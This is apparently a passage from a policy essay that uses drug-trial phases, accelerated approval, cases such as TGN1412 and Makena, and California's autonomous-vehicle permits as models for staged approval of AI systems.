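Finally, the evidence should be about the outcome the programme is meant to change. If that outcome is rare, measuring it takes a large, expensive trial. A trial needs about 3,800 participants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in pregnancies from 3% to 2%, and more if it assigns whole schools instead of individuals. Of the 13 trials that Muhlhausen reviewed, 12 had fewer than 3,400 participants in total. Small trials will therefore often have to rely on changes in behaviour, which a funder can accept as grounds for a modest expansion. That expansion should be large enough to show whether pregnancies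 fall, and any further growth should depend on the result.

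## How does drug testing widen exposure phase by phase?

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it normally tests the drug on a few dozen people, then a few hundred, then a few thousand. Each phase limits how many people are exposed and produces the evidence for the next. The Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program stopped requiring such evidence from its larger grantees. The table follows an imaginary arthritis pill through these phases, using the trial sizes in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Phases of an investigation*.

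| Step | People exposed | Question | Who can stop it | What opens the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal studies | None | Is there a dose that is probably safe to try in people? | The company | An ethics board approves the trial, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not block it within 30 days |
| Phase 1 | 20 to 80 | How does the body handle the pill, and what side effects appear as the dose rises? | The company, the trial's doctors, the ethics board or the FDA | Enough data to design a sound Phase 2 trial |
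| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Does the pill seem to help, and what are its common short-term side effects? | The same | Preliminary evidence that it works |
| Phase 3 | Several hundred to several thousand | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | The same, often on the advice of an independent monitoring board | Results good enough to support an application to sell it |
| FDA review | Nobody new | Does the evidence support the proposed use? | The FDA | Approval |
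| General use | Possibly millions | What harms were too rare or too slow for the trials to show? | The FDA or the company | None, but sales can continue only while the benefits seem to outweigh the risks |

The FDA makes the formal decision at only two of these gates, the start of human trials and the start of sales. In between, the company usually decides whether a drug has done well enough to continue, though the FDA can halt a trial at any time by issuing a clinical hold. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *General principles of the IND submission* (2011), the FDA's main concern in every phase is the safety and rights of the participants, and in Phases 2 and 3 it also looks at the scientific quality of the trials.

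AI developers also set their own gates, but a drug company has much more reason to be strict. If it lets a useless drug through Phase 2, it pays for a large Phase 3 trial that will probably fail, and then it has nothing to sell. The company also can't submit only its best trial. According to a fact sheet from the Florida Department of Health, the application includes all the animal and human data.

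### Six volunteers in an hour

Limiting the number of participants doesn't help much if everyone given the drug in a small trial gets hurt. On 13 March 2006, six healthy men at a private research unit in London became the first people to receive TGN1412, an antibody that directly stimulates the immune system's T cells. Two other men received a placebo. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), who treated the men in intensive care, described what happened in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial*.

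Staff gave the infusions 10 minutes apart, starting at 8 a.m., and the sixth man to get the drug received it at 9 a.m. Five of the men developed severe headaches 50 to 90 minutes after their infusions, so staff had dosed nearly everyone before the first man could have shown any sign of trouble. The men's blood pressure fell after about four hours. Within 16 hours all six were critically ill, with lung injury and kidney failure. All survived, but two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days.

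If the staff had waited two hours after the first man's dose, they would have seen him fall ill, though they might have dismissed his headache and back pain. If they had waited until the next day, the reaction would have been unmistakable, and one man would have been in intensive care instead of six. All six reacted in much the same way, so the last five doses injured five more men and added very little information.

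Outside reviewers had approved this schedule. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) found that the UK drug regulator's medical assessor had not questioned the time between doses, and that the ethics committee had not questioned a plan to dose eight people within two hours. A response to the committee on the company's notepaper had already discussed this type of reaction, a sudden release of inflammatory proteins called cytokines, and rated the risk as low. It promised that staff would monitor cytokine levels closely. But under the trial's protocol, an outside laboratory analysed blood samples eight hours after the infusions, too late to protect the other volunteers.

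The animal studies had also misled the researchers. They had based the starting dose on a fraction of the amount expected to cause no harm, and a later review, *TGN1412*, calls this "dangerously wrong". A subtle difference between the human and monkey versions of the drug's target may explain why the antibody was so much more potent in people. The review also says that the monkeys had released low levels of cytokines, which should have prompted more caution, and that the researchers had run too few laboratory tests on human cells.

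### Rules for stopping

A UK expert group responded with 22 recommendations, as Day (2006) reported in *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*. The European Medicines Agency issued a guideline in 2007 as a direct result of the trial. It revised the guideline after a volunteer died in 2016 in another early trial, in Rennes, France, according to *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development*.

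The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) says that one person in each group should normally receive the drug first, with at most one other person receiving a placebo at the same time. The researchers then wait, for a period that depends on how the drug acts and how uncertain they are about it, and review the data before dosing anyone else. A company can depart from this only if it gives a scientific reason. The TGN1412 volunteers' information sheet explained that doses were staggered "for practical reasons", which would be a poor justification for a short interval.

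The guideline also requires the protocol to set a maximum exposure and the largest permitted increase in dose from one group to the next. Researchers can lengthen the review between groups if new data call for it, but to shorten it, they need formal approval of a protocol change. In trials with healthy volunteers, dosing must stop if one person has a serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or if two people in the same group have severe reactions not classed as "serious". Researchers cannot repeat a dose that triggered a stopping rule. They can restart dosing without formal approval only if the case meets conditions written down beforehand.

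The trial in Rennes shows why it is useful to write these rules in advance. The evening after his fifth daily dose, one volunteer went to hospital. The next morning, the investigators gave the rest of his group another dose. The man later died, and several of the others fell seriously ill. At the time, the doctors could still hope that his illness was unrelated to the drug. Under a rule that stops dosing after one possible reaction, they wouldn't have had to determine whether the drug was the cause before stopping.

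Cancer trials often use a simple rule for raising doses. Three patients get the same dose, and if none has a severe side effect, the next three get a higher one. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and researchers raise it only if none of those three has a severe side effect. Two or more severe side effects at a dose end the increases. Under this rule, if a dose severely harms 10% of patients, researchers will move to a higher one about 91% of the time. That falls to about half the time for a dose that harms 30%, and about 17% for one that harms 50%. Researchers can catch very toxic doses quickly this way, but six patients are too few to estimate precisely how often a dose causes severe side effects.

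In larger trials, patients and their doctors usually don't know who is taking the drug, so they may not notice that one group is doing worse. Many Phase 3 trials therefore have an independent monitoring board, which can see the results for each group while the trial is running. The board can recommend stopping the trial if the drug is harming patients, has little chance of working, or works so well that it would be wrong to keep giving other patients a placebo.

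Checking a trial's results before it ends raises the chance of a false positive. If a board checked the results five times and used the usual 5% significance level each time, a useless drug would have about a 14% chance of producing a "significant" difference at least once. Trial designers reduce this risk by fixing the number of checks beforehand and requiring much stronger evidence at the early ones, for example a result that chance would produce less than once in a thousand trials.

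Phase 1 trials have weaker protection of this kind. The European guideline requires a written decision from any safety committee before the trial moves on, but it only recommends that companies consider including independent experts.

Serious accidents in first trials seem to be rare. The UK regulator, the MHRA, described their safety record as excellent in *Dose escalation* (2018), with London and Rennes as the two well-publicised exceptions. But outsiders have had trouble checking such claims. The Royal Statistical Society tried to obtain figures on the risks under the Freedom of Information Act, and recommended that regulators help companies share data on serious reactions.

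### Why most drugs fail

*Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) gives pass rates for 10,954 development programmes between 2014 and 2023. A programme is one drug for one disease, so a drug tested against three diseases counts three times. The last column applies the rates to 1,000 programmes entering Phase 1.

| Step | Share that pass | Left from 1,000 programmes |
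|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 47.3% | 473 |
| Phase 2 | 28.0% | 132 |
| Phase 3 | 55.0% | 73 |
| FDA review | 91.8% | 67 |

Only 6.7% of programmes reach the market, down from 10.4% in an analysis published in 2014. Chancellor works for Citeline, which sells the database behind these figures. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, warn that databases curated by the industry may be subject to selection bias. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, argue that calculating success from one phase to the next is itself biased. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* estimates overall success at 8.5%. According to all these sources, roughly nine in ten attempts fail. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report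 Finds Credible Signal*, reports that industry-wide success rates in 2025 were the same as the year before.

Drug programmes stop most often at Phase 2, usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients. Drugs that get this far have shown promise in the laboratory, and usually in animals, and have passed Phase 1, yet 72% of programmes go no further. The earlier evidence is enough to justify a small trial but far from enough to justify general sale.

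Drugs designed with AI may show the same weakness. Roland compares programmes at small companies and finds that 75% of those using AI passed Phase 1, a substantially higher rate than the others. In Phase 2, the two groups did about equally well. The sample is small, but it suggests that AI has so far helped more with designing drugs that people can tolerate than with choosing drugs that will cure them.

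Phase 3 failures are more surprising because these drugs had already done well in patients. About 45% still fail, which is close to the result for i3's upper-tier strategies, half of which did not clearly repeat their earlier success. Some of the reasons are probably the same, including the tendency to pick candidates whose early results were partly luck. Phase 2 trials are also smaller and often shorter than Phase 3 trials, and may measure a change in a blood test where Phase 3 measures whether patients live longer.

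Companies sometimes stop testing a drug for commercial reasons, not because it is useless or dangerous. *Pharmaceutical Drug Lifecycle* (2026), a review of drug development, attributes 56% of failures in Phases 2 and 3 to lack of efficacy and 28% to safety. But Epistemic AI (2026), a company whose software analyses trial records, found that business decisions were the leading reason for ending trials in these phases. The two findings may partly describe the same events, since a company whose drug works slightly less well than a rival's can record the decision to stop as commercial. Chancellor also names weak market potential as a leading cause. A staged system that relies on companies to continue testing will therefore lose some useful products that wouldn't earn enough.

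A low pass rate early in testing can also be a good sign. More than 75% of programmes passed Phase 1 between 2006 and 2008, compared with less than 40% between 2021 and 2023. Chancellor explains that companies now include more patients in Phase 1 and look for early signs that the drug works, so they can drop weak candidates before paying for larger trials. Effective screening should have raised success rates in Phases 2 and 3, but those rates also fell. Harder diseases and stronger competition may have outweighed the benefit of better screening.

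### What a trial of thousands cannot find

The main trial of Pfizer and BioNTech's covid-19 vaccine enrolled about 44,000 people, half of whom received the vaccine. It was much larger than most Phase 3 trials, but it did not reveal that the vaccine can cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. The United States authorised the vaccine for emergency use in December 2020. In the spring of 2021, health officials in Israel and doctors in the US military noticed cases of myocarditis, mostly in young men within a few days of a second dose.

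By June, Americans had received nearly 300 million doses of the two mRNA vaccines, Pfizer's and Moderna's. The national reporting system had received about 41 reports of myocarditis per million second doses among males aged 12 to 29, compared with about 2 per million among older men. At the higher rate, researchers would have expected only about one case in the Pfizer trial even if all 22,000 vaccinated participants had been young men, and most were not. By the rule of three, they would have had to vaccinate about 73,000 young men to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. One case would still have proved little, because ordinary viral infections also cause myocarditis.

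Anyone can submit a report to the US system, so the reports alone couldn't prove that the vaccines were responsible. The link was convincing because the cases were concentrated in one age group and sex, occurred soon after the second dose, and were well above the number officials would have expected without vaccination. Researchers then used medical records to compare rates directly. The FDA added a warning in June 2021, and US officials judged that the benefits still outweighed the risk. Later that year, Sweden and Finland stopped giving Moderna's vaccine to young men but kept offering it to older people. A regulator that finds a harm late can reduce exposure for the people most at risk without withdrawing the product from everyone.

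Myocarditis was relatively easy to find because it is unusual in young men and appeared within days. A small increase in a common illness is much harder to notice. Suppose 1% of patients would have a heart attack in a given year without a drug, and the drug raises this to 1.1%. If a million people took it, there would be 1,000 extra heart attacks a year, but no individual doctor would see anything odd. A trial would need about 163,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

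### Why the method suits drugs

This system works partly because the pill a pharmacist sells contains the same compound as the pill in the trial. Even before human trials begin, the European Medicines Agency requires the material in the main animal studies to be representative of what the first volunteers will receive. Biological drugs are harder to keep constant because their complex molecules can vary from batch to batch.

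It also helps that researchers can usually agree on what to measure, such as pain, tumour size or deaths. When the outcome that matters takes many years to appear, the FDA sometimes grants accelerated approval based on an earlier sign.

The side effects of a new arthritis pill are also almost entirely confined to the people who take it, so limiting a trial to 300 participants limits the harm. This separation between patients also lets researchers give the drug to some and not to others and compare the two groups. Antibiotics are a partial exception because resistant infections can spread to people who never took the drug, as in the earlier tuberculosis example.

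These phases would produce little evidence if companies had no reason to run trials. Developing a new drug costs an estimated $173 million, according to the same cost study, or about $516 million counting the drugs that fail and $879 million counting the cost of capital as well, all in 2018 dollars. Companies pay this because US law forbids them to sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, and since 1962 they have had to show that the drug is effective as well as safe.

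Dietary supplements show what happens without such a ban. Under a 1994 law, American companies can sell them without first proving to the FDA that they work. A company can sell fish oil without running a large trial, and paying for one would risk a result that hurt sales. A drug company that skips the trial can't sell the drug.

This incentive weakens after approval. Doctors can legally prescribe an approved drug for other conditions, so its maker can earn money from uses it never tested, although it can't freely advertise them. Companies also have little reason to test whether a cheap, unpatented drug might treat a second disease, because the company that paid for the trial would share the extra sales with every competitor that makes the same pill. Governments and charities therefore have to pay for most of that research.

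Phased testing also makes patients wait longer for new drugs. Median clinical development time reached 10 years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026), which attributes the slow pace to the time spent recruiting patients, the length of the trials and the gaps between them. Shortening those gaps would bring good drugs to patients sooner without exposing anyone to a less-tested product, as long as researchers still had time to review the results.

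## What happens when drugs are approved before the evidence is complete?

Many patients with a fatal disease will die before a ten-year testing programme ends. Regulators therefore let companies sell some drugs before the usual evidence is complete, on condition that they supply the rest later. Some patients gain years of life this way. But a company that can already sell its drug has much less reason to finish testing it.

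### The cost of waiting

A 1962 law required American companies to prove that new drugs worked. According to *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, the FDA approved an average of 50 innovative drugs a year in 1955–60, but only 17 a year in 1965–70. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman calculated that the law had harmed patients far more by slowing the arrival of new drugs than it had helped them by reducing the number of useless ones on the market.

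Part of the decline probably had other causes, because fewer new drugs were also appearing in Britain, which had not passed a similar law. Some of the missing American drugs would have been useless, and the law was meant to keep those out. But Peltzman thought doctors had been quick to abandon such drugs even before 1962.

*Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) goes further and argues that the FDA does net harm. It compares American approvals before and after 1962, the United States with other countries, and approved uses of drugs with the off-label uses that doctors choose. Officials also have a reason to be too cautious, because the victims of a dangerous drug may hold them to account for approving it, while people who die waiting for a good drug rarely learn that it could have saved them.

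Critics of the FDA often cite beta-blockers, which slow the heart and help prevent deaths after a heart attack. In the early 1970s European doctors could prescribe several, but American doctors had only one. The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, which was not available in the United States, could save 10,000 American lives a year. The FDA did not approve a beta-blocker to prevent deaths among heart attack survivors until November 1981.

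The beta-blocker practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes and cause dangerous scarring in the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. The most convincing trial tested a different beta-blocker, timolol, and appeared only seven months before the FDA approved that drug for heart attack survivors. Earlier trials had suggested a similar benefit since about 1974, so the number of deaths one can blame on the FDA's delay depends on how much evidence it should have waited for.

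In the 1980s, doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide to some heart attack survivors because irregular heartbeats predicted sudden death and these drugs suppressed them. When researchers finally compared the drugs with a placebo, they found that the drugs increased the risk of death. Of the 755 patients taking them, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking the placebo.

The right standard of proof for a drug depends on the disease, because approving a useless drug and rejecting a good one both lead to deaths. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, weighed these two harms using data on the burden of each disease. The usual standard gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing a trial. In an earlier version of the paper, Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated that the best figure for pancreatic cancer, a terminal illness with no existing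 therapy, was 27.9%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, they found that 2.5% was too lenient.

In the earlier example, 15 of 100 candidates work and each trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Raising the threshold to 27.9%, with trials of the same size, would let through nearly three more good drugs and about 22 more useless ones. This is worth doing only if rejecting a good drug does about eight times as much harm as approving a useless one. That may well be true for pancreatic cancer, although useless drugs still have side effects, and a lower standard would encourage companies to submit weaker candidates. The trade would look much better if the regulator could approve all these drugs provisionally and then remove the useless ones.

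### Three ways to sell a drug early

| Route | What the regulator relaxes | What the company owes later | How permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| US accelerated approval, since 1992 | The company can show an effect on a substitute measure instead of a direct benefit to patients | A confirmatory trial | The FDA withdraws it or the company gives it up; there is no expiry date |
| EU conditional authorisation, since 2006 | The company can submit less complete data if the drug meets an unmet need and the benefit of having it now outweighs the risk | Specific studies by agreed dates | It lasts one year, and the company has to apply for renewal |
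| US emergency use authorisation, since 2004 | It only has to be reasonable to believe that the product may be effective, and that its benefits outweigh its risks | Usually monitoring and reports of harm, plus any other conditions the FDA sets | The FDA revokes it, or the government ends the emergency declaration |

Accelerated approval saves time because substitute measures respond sooner than the outcomes patients care about. A cancer trial may need five years to show that patients live longer, but only one to show that their tumours shrink. According to HHS OIG's *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, the effect on the substitute has to make a real benefit "reasonably likely". The company then runs a confirmatory trial, usually while the drug is on sale, to check that the benefit is real.

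Emergency authorisation has the lowest standard of the three, but the FDA can end it quickly. In March 2020 the agency authorised hydroxychloroquine for some hospital patients with covid-19, and revoked the authorisation in June after a large trial found no benefit. The agency can also require a good trial before emergency authorisation when there is time to run one. For covid-19 vaccines, it asked for much more evidence than the legal minimum, including large randomised trials and about two months of follow-up. *Peltzman Revisited* concludes that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

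### Did companies finish the trials?

The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services counted 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021. By May 2022, 104 of them still had unfinished confirmatory trials, and 35 of those had a trial past its original deadline. Four were five to nearly 12 years late. The inspector general estimated that Medicare and Medicaid, the two main public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on drugs with overdue trials.

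Of the 278 approvals, 35 (about 13%) have overdue trials. That is less alarming than the more commonly quoted figure of a third, which counts only approvals with unfinished trials. But the 13% leaves out trials that finished late, and it includes approvals only a year old, which have not had time to miss their deadlines.

Studies of cancer drugs show more clearly what happened to each approval. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, JAMA, 2024) looked at approvals with more than five years of follow-up. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) covered a slightly longer period, and *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* went back to 1992. All three count each use of a drug separately, because the FDA may approve the same drug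 for several cancers.

| Study | Approvals counted | Moved to regular approval | Withdrawn | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* | 166, from 1992 to 2022 | 61% | 18% | 20% |
| Naci and colleagues | 90, from 2012 to 2020 | 57% | 18% | 26% |
| Liu and colleagues | 46, from 2013 to 2017 | 63% | 22% | 15% |

In the longest study, regular approval took a median of 3.1 years and withdrawal a median of 3.8 years. *Exposure to US Cancer Drugs With Lack of Confirmed Benefit* (Parikh, Hubbard and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar withdrawal rate of 23% for 66 uses approved between 2009 and 2022.

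Regular approval doesn't mean a drug helps people live longer. In the study by Naci and colleagues, 51 uses reached regular approval, but only 25 of them had evidence of longer survival. The FDA gave the others regular approval based on substitute measures. Liu and colleagues also counted improvements in quality of life, but still found a benefit in only 20 of 46 cases. Some of the remaining drugs may have benefits that are hard to measure. For example, a trial can miss a real gain in survival if patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their cancer grows.

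The FDA can also grant regular approval from the start based on a substitute measure, and the company then usually has no confirmatory trial to finish. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that most adult cancer approvals over two decades were regular approvals of this kind, for new uses of existing drugs. Counting only accelerated approvals therefore understates how often the FDA accepts incomplete evidence.

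### What patients gained

Naci and colleagues estimated that early access gave 178,708 Medicare patients about 76,000 more years of life in total, or five months each on average. But 68% of the total came from three approvals: nivolumab for melanoma, pembrolizumab for lung cancer, and a combination that added pemetrexed for lung cancer. Forty-one of the 90 approvals brought no gain, and four appeared to shorten lives. About 17% of the patients received a drug for a use that the company or the FDA later withdrew, and by 2020 this share had risen to 26%.

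A few large successes produced most of the benefit, as they did in the early portfolio of Development Innovation Ventures. The failures were more serious than in that portfolio because patients took the drugs, and some suffered side effects without benefit or missed a better treatment. Medicare also spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained, well above the $100,000 to $150,000 that American analysts usually consider good value. The cost per year of life gained was about $26,000 for melanoma and $4.5 million for breast cancer. These figures may overstate the cost, because the main estimate assumed no gain wherever survival data were missing.

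The breast cancer figure is partly the result of slow decisions. Final decisions took an average of 16 months for uses that extended survival and 36 months for uses that did not, so more patients received drugs that did not extend survival. Slow companies may not be the only reason for the difference, since a trial of a very effective drug can produce a clear answer sooner.

### Makena and imatinib

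Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby. The FDA approved it in February 2011 based on a trial of 463 women. Of those who received the hormone, 36% gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those who received a placebo. Premature babies are more likely to fall ill or die, so the FDA accepted a reduction in early births in place of direct evidence that the babies were healthier.

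The confirmatory trial had started in 2009 but did not finish until 2018. American doctors were already recommending the hormone, and few women wanted to risk getting a placebo, so researchers recruited most of the 1,708 participants abroad. The 2019 results showed no benefit. About 11% of women in each group gave birth before 35 weeks, and babies in the two groups were about equally likely to have serious health problems.

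The FDA's advisers voted 9–7 in October 2019 to withdraw Makena, and a year later the agency's drug centre proposed doing so. The maker refused and asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022. The advisers there voted 14–1 for withdrawal. The FDA ordered the drug off the market in April 2023, four years after the trial had failed.

The maker argued that the second trial had included too few high-risk women. This was reasonable, because early births were much rarer in that trial's placebo group than in the first's. But the maker had no good evidence that Makena made babies healthier in any group of women, and it was asking the FDA to leave the drug on sale while researchers looked for that evidence.

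Early approval worked out much better for imatinib, which treats chronic myeloid leukaemia. The FDA approved it in May 2001, after less than three months of review, for patients whose disease was advanced or for whom the older treatment had failed. The main studies had no comparison group, but imatinib restored normal blood counts in most patients with the early form of the disease and removed the cancerous cells from many patients' bone marrow. In a later randomised trial of 1,106 newly diagnosed patients, about 3% of those taking imatinib had progressed to advanced disease after 18 months, compared with 8.5% of those on the older treatment. After ten years, about 83% of the imatinib group were alive.

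Imatinib blocks the abnormal protein that drives this leukaemia, so a fall in the number of cancerous cells was good evidence that the drug was treating the disease itself. But researchers did not know how Makena's hormone was supposed to prevent early births. Knowing how a drug works makes a substitute measure more trustworthy, though the heart drugs of the 1980s were also based on a plausible theory.

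### Starting the trial before approval

Congress reformed accelerated approval in December 2022. According to Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA*, some companies had not enrolled any patients in their confirmatory trials, or even finalised a protocol, more than a year after approval. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug. FDA Law Blog's *When is a Confirmatory Trial Underway or Conducted with Due Diligence Enough* (2025) describes how the agency can also set enrolment targets and a completion date. If a company doesn't pursue the trial diligently, the FDA can withdraw approval. Companies have to report progress every six months, according to RAPS.

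Under the law, the FDA "may" require a confirmatory trial to be underway before it grants accelerated approval, so much depends on how the agency uses this power. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency said it "generally intends" to require this, as Gibson Dunn's *FDA to Require Confirmatory Trials Be Underway Prior to Accelerated Approval* (2025) reports. According to Targeted Oncology's summary of the FDA's test, the trial needs a target completion date, signs of progress and some patients already enrolled. The guidance, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway*, was still a draft in May 2026.

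Starting the confirmatory trial early probably helps. In *The On- and Off-Ramps of Oncology Accelerated Approval* (2022), FDA staff led by Lola Fashoyin-Aje compared cancer approvals by whether the confirmatory trial was already running. Among approvals that were later withdrawn, the median time on the market was 3.8 years when the trial was already running and 7.3 years when it was not. Companies may have started early on the drugs that were easiest to test, so requiring an early start might not save the full three and a half years. Makena's trial was also running before approval and still took most of a decade.

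The reform also replaced the formal hearing that had delayed the Makena decision with a process that should be faster, in which the company can meet the commissioner and appeal in writing. But the FDA still has to decide to use it.

### One trial instead of two

In 2026 the FDA also changed what it expects before regular approval. It had traditionally wanted two convincing trials, but Prasad and Makary (2026) announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one trial plus "confirmatory evidence" would normally be enough. Makary was the FDA's commissioner and Prasad ran its centre for biological products. Confirmatory evidence differs from a confirmatory trial because the company supplies it before approval. It can include research on how the drug works, results in a related disease or experience with similar drugs.

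A useless drug has a one in 40 chance of passing one trial at the usual standard, and a one in 1,600 chance of passing two. If only one trial is required, good drugs reach patients sooner, but confirmatory evidence has to make up for the missing second trial. Requiring only one may also change less than it seems to. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 the most common number of studies behind a new approval was already one.

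In June, the agency turned the announcement into draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (FDA, 2026). Under the draft, a drug that seemed unlikely to work before its trial might need a stronger result than usual, while strong supporting evidence could make a weaker result acceptable. This resembles the flexible standard of Isakov and colleagues, although they focused on the severity of the disease. In the draft, the FDA also prefers direct measures of benefit to substitute measures. *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, suggests that this preference could signal a change in the FDA's attitude to accelerated approval.

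When a drug gets regular approval after one trial, the FDA can order further safety studies, but the company usually doesn't have to test again whether the drug works, even though the first result may have been misleadingly positive. Accelerated approval protects patients more in this respect, because it legally requires the company to do that further testing.

The way the FDA announced its policies also caused problems. Former FDA officials raised concerns about it in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026). Makary resigned in May. *FDA uses informal channel to disavow Makary's informal policy pronouncements* (BioCentury, 2026) reports that in July his acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, disowned some of the policies Makary had announced in journal articles. Diamantas did this in an unreleased letter to a member of Congress, which left companies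 and patients uncertain about the rules. He then resigned, effective 4 December (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). These changes matter because a company planning a five-year trial needs a standard that stays in place when the FDA's leadership changes.

### Why permission is hard to take back

Once a drug is approved, its maker can profit from delaying the confirmatory trial. A company whose doubtful drug brings in $200 million a year can collect another $600 million by finishing the trial three years late. Patients who believe the drug is helping them will also fight to keep it, and their doctors may support them.

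Withdrawal may not stop doctors from prescribing a drug for the withdrawn use. Many cancer drugs have several approved uses, so they stay on sale when the FDA withdraws approval for one of them.

A deadline for confirming that a drug works does little good if it is too far away. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm for Alzheimer's disease because it removed protein deposits from the brain, and gave its maker, Biogen, until 2030 to complete the confirmatory trial. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024 with the trial unfinished. In January 2025 the HHS inspector general criticised the approvals of Aduhelm, Makena and the muscular dystrophy drug Exondys, according to BioSpace's *Inspector General Questions FDA’s Accelerated Approval for Biogen, Sarepta Drugs*. BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025) adds that the review found no malfeasance or systemic problems.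 The FDA agreed to keep better records of its dealings with companies, but rejected a proposal to send more applications to its internal review council.

European regulators can keep renewing a drug's one-year authorisation, even though requiring the company to ask for more time should make withdrawal easier. Translarna, another muscular dystrophy drug, received conditional authorisation in 2014 and missed the main goal of its confirmatory trial in 2015. Regulators renewed the authorisation and asked for a further trial, which also missed its main goal. The European Medicines Agency's expert committee recommended against renewal in September 2023, but the maker contested this and the European Commission asked for another review. The drug stayed authorised until March 2025 because a conditional authorisation remains valid while a renewal decision is pending.

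Withdrawal can be fast when the company cooperates. Blenrep, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, failed its confirmatory trial in November 2022. Within weeks, its maker, GSK, began withdrawing it in the United States at the FDA's request. In Europe, GSK contested the withdrawal, and the drug stayed authorised until February 2024. US and European regulators approved Blenrep again in 2025, in combination with other medicines, after new trials succeeded.

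Expiry therefore matters most when a company resists, and it has to be automatic to work. Permission would end on a fixed date unless the regulator had already found the new evidence good enough, and appealing would not extend the permission. A bill that Representative Frank Pallone introduced in 2022 would have made accelerated approvals expire, but Congress left that provision out of the final reform.

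Automatic expiry could take a good drug for a rare disease off the market just because recruiting patients for its trial took too long. A regulator could reduce this harm by letting existing patients continue treatment after the deadline while stopping new prescriptions. The company would then lose enough sales to have a reason to hurry, and nobody would lose a medicine that was already helping them.

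## Which laws already make AI systems earn wider use?

Some governments already apply staged approval to AI systems that do a single job. California makes companies test driverless cars with a person at the wheel, then without one, before they can offer them to the public. The United States and Britain have adapted their procedures for new medical devices to software that reads scans or checks moles for cancer. California's deployment permits lack the automatic expiry date that would make early drug approvals easier to end, but the state can suspend a permit immediately, as it did in 2023.

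### California's permits

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads. To carry passengers in such a car, a company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The DMV proposed new rules in April 2025 and adopted them a year later. The table shows the steps for ordinary cars, based on the DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, and the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*.

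| Step | What the DMV requires first | What the CPUC can then allow |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | A safety case | Free rides |
| Testing without a driver | 50,000 self-driven miles with a safety driver, and a safety case | Free rides, if the company has a plan to protect passengers |
| Public deployment without a driver | Another 50,000 miles with no driver, and a safety case | Paid rides |

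The CPUC also has a permit for paid rides with a safety driver. Only the two permits for paid rides allow strangers to share a car, according to Inside Global Tech's *CPUC Issues Its First Autonomous Vehicle Drivered Deployment Permits* (2022).

The test miles have to cover the conditions in which the company wants to operate, such as particular areas, road types and times of day. Low-speed vehicles need only 10,000 miles at each step. Self-driving heavy trucks, which California previously banned, need 500,000 miles at each step, and companies can drive up to 400,000 of those in other states.

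The safety case has to cover the car's software, its cybersecurity, the staff who assist it remotely and the company's plans for handling accidents. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's analysis, contrasts this with the federal system, in which the road safety agency, NHTSA, has encouraged companies for nearly a decade to publish voluntary safety assessments. NHTSA doesn't approve these assessments, and companies have tended to submit general descriptions of their products.

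The DMV grants a deployment permit only if it is satisfied that the car "does not pose an unreasonable risk". Covington notes that the rules don't define "unreasonable risk", so a company can't tell beforehand exactly what it has to prove, and the DMV can be lenient or strict.

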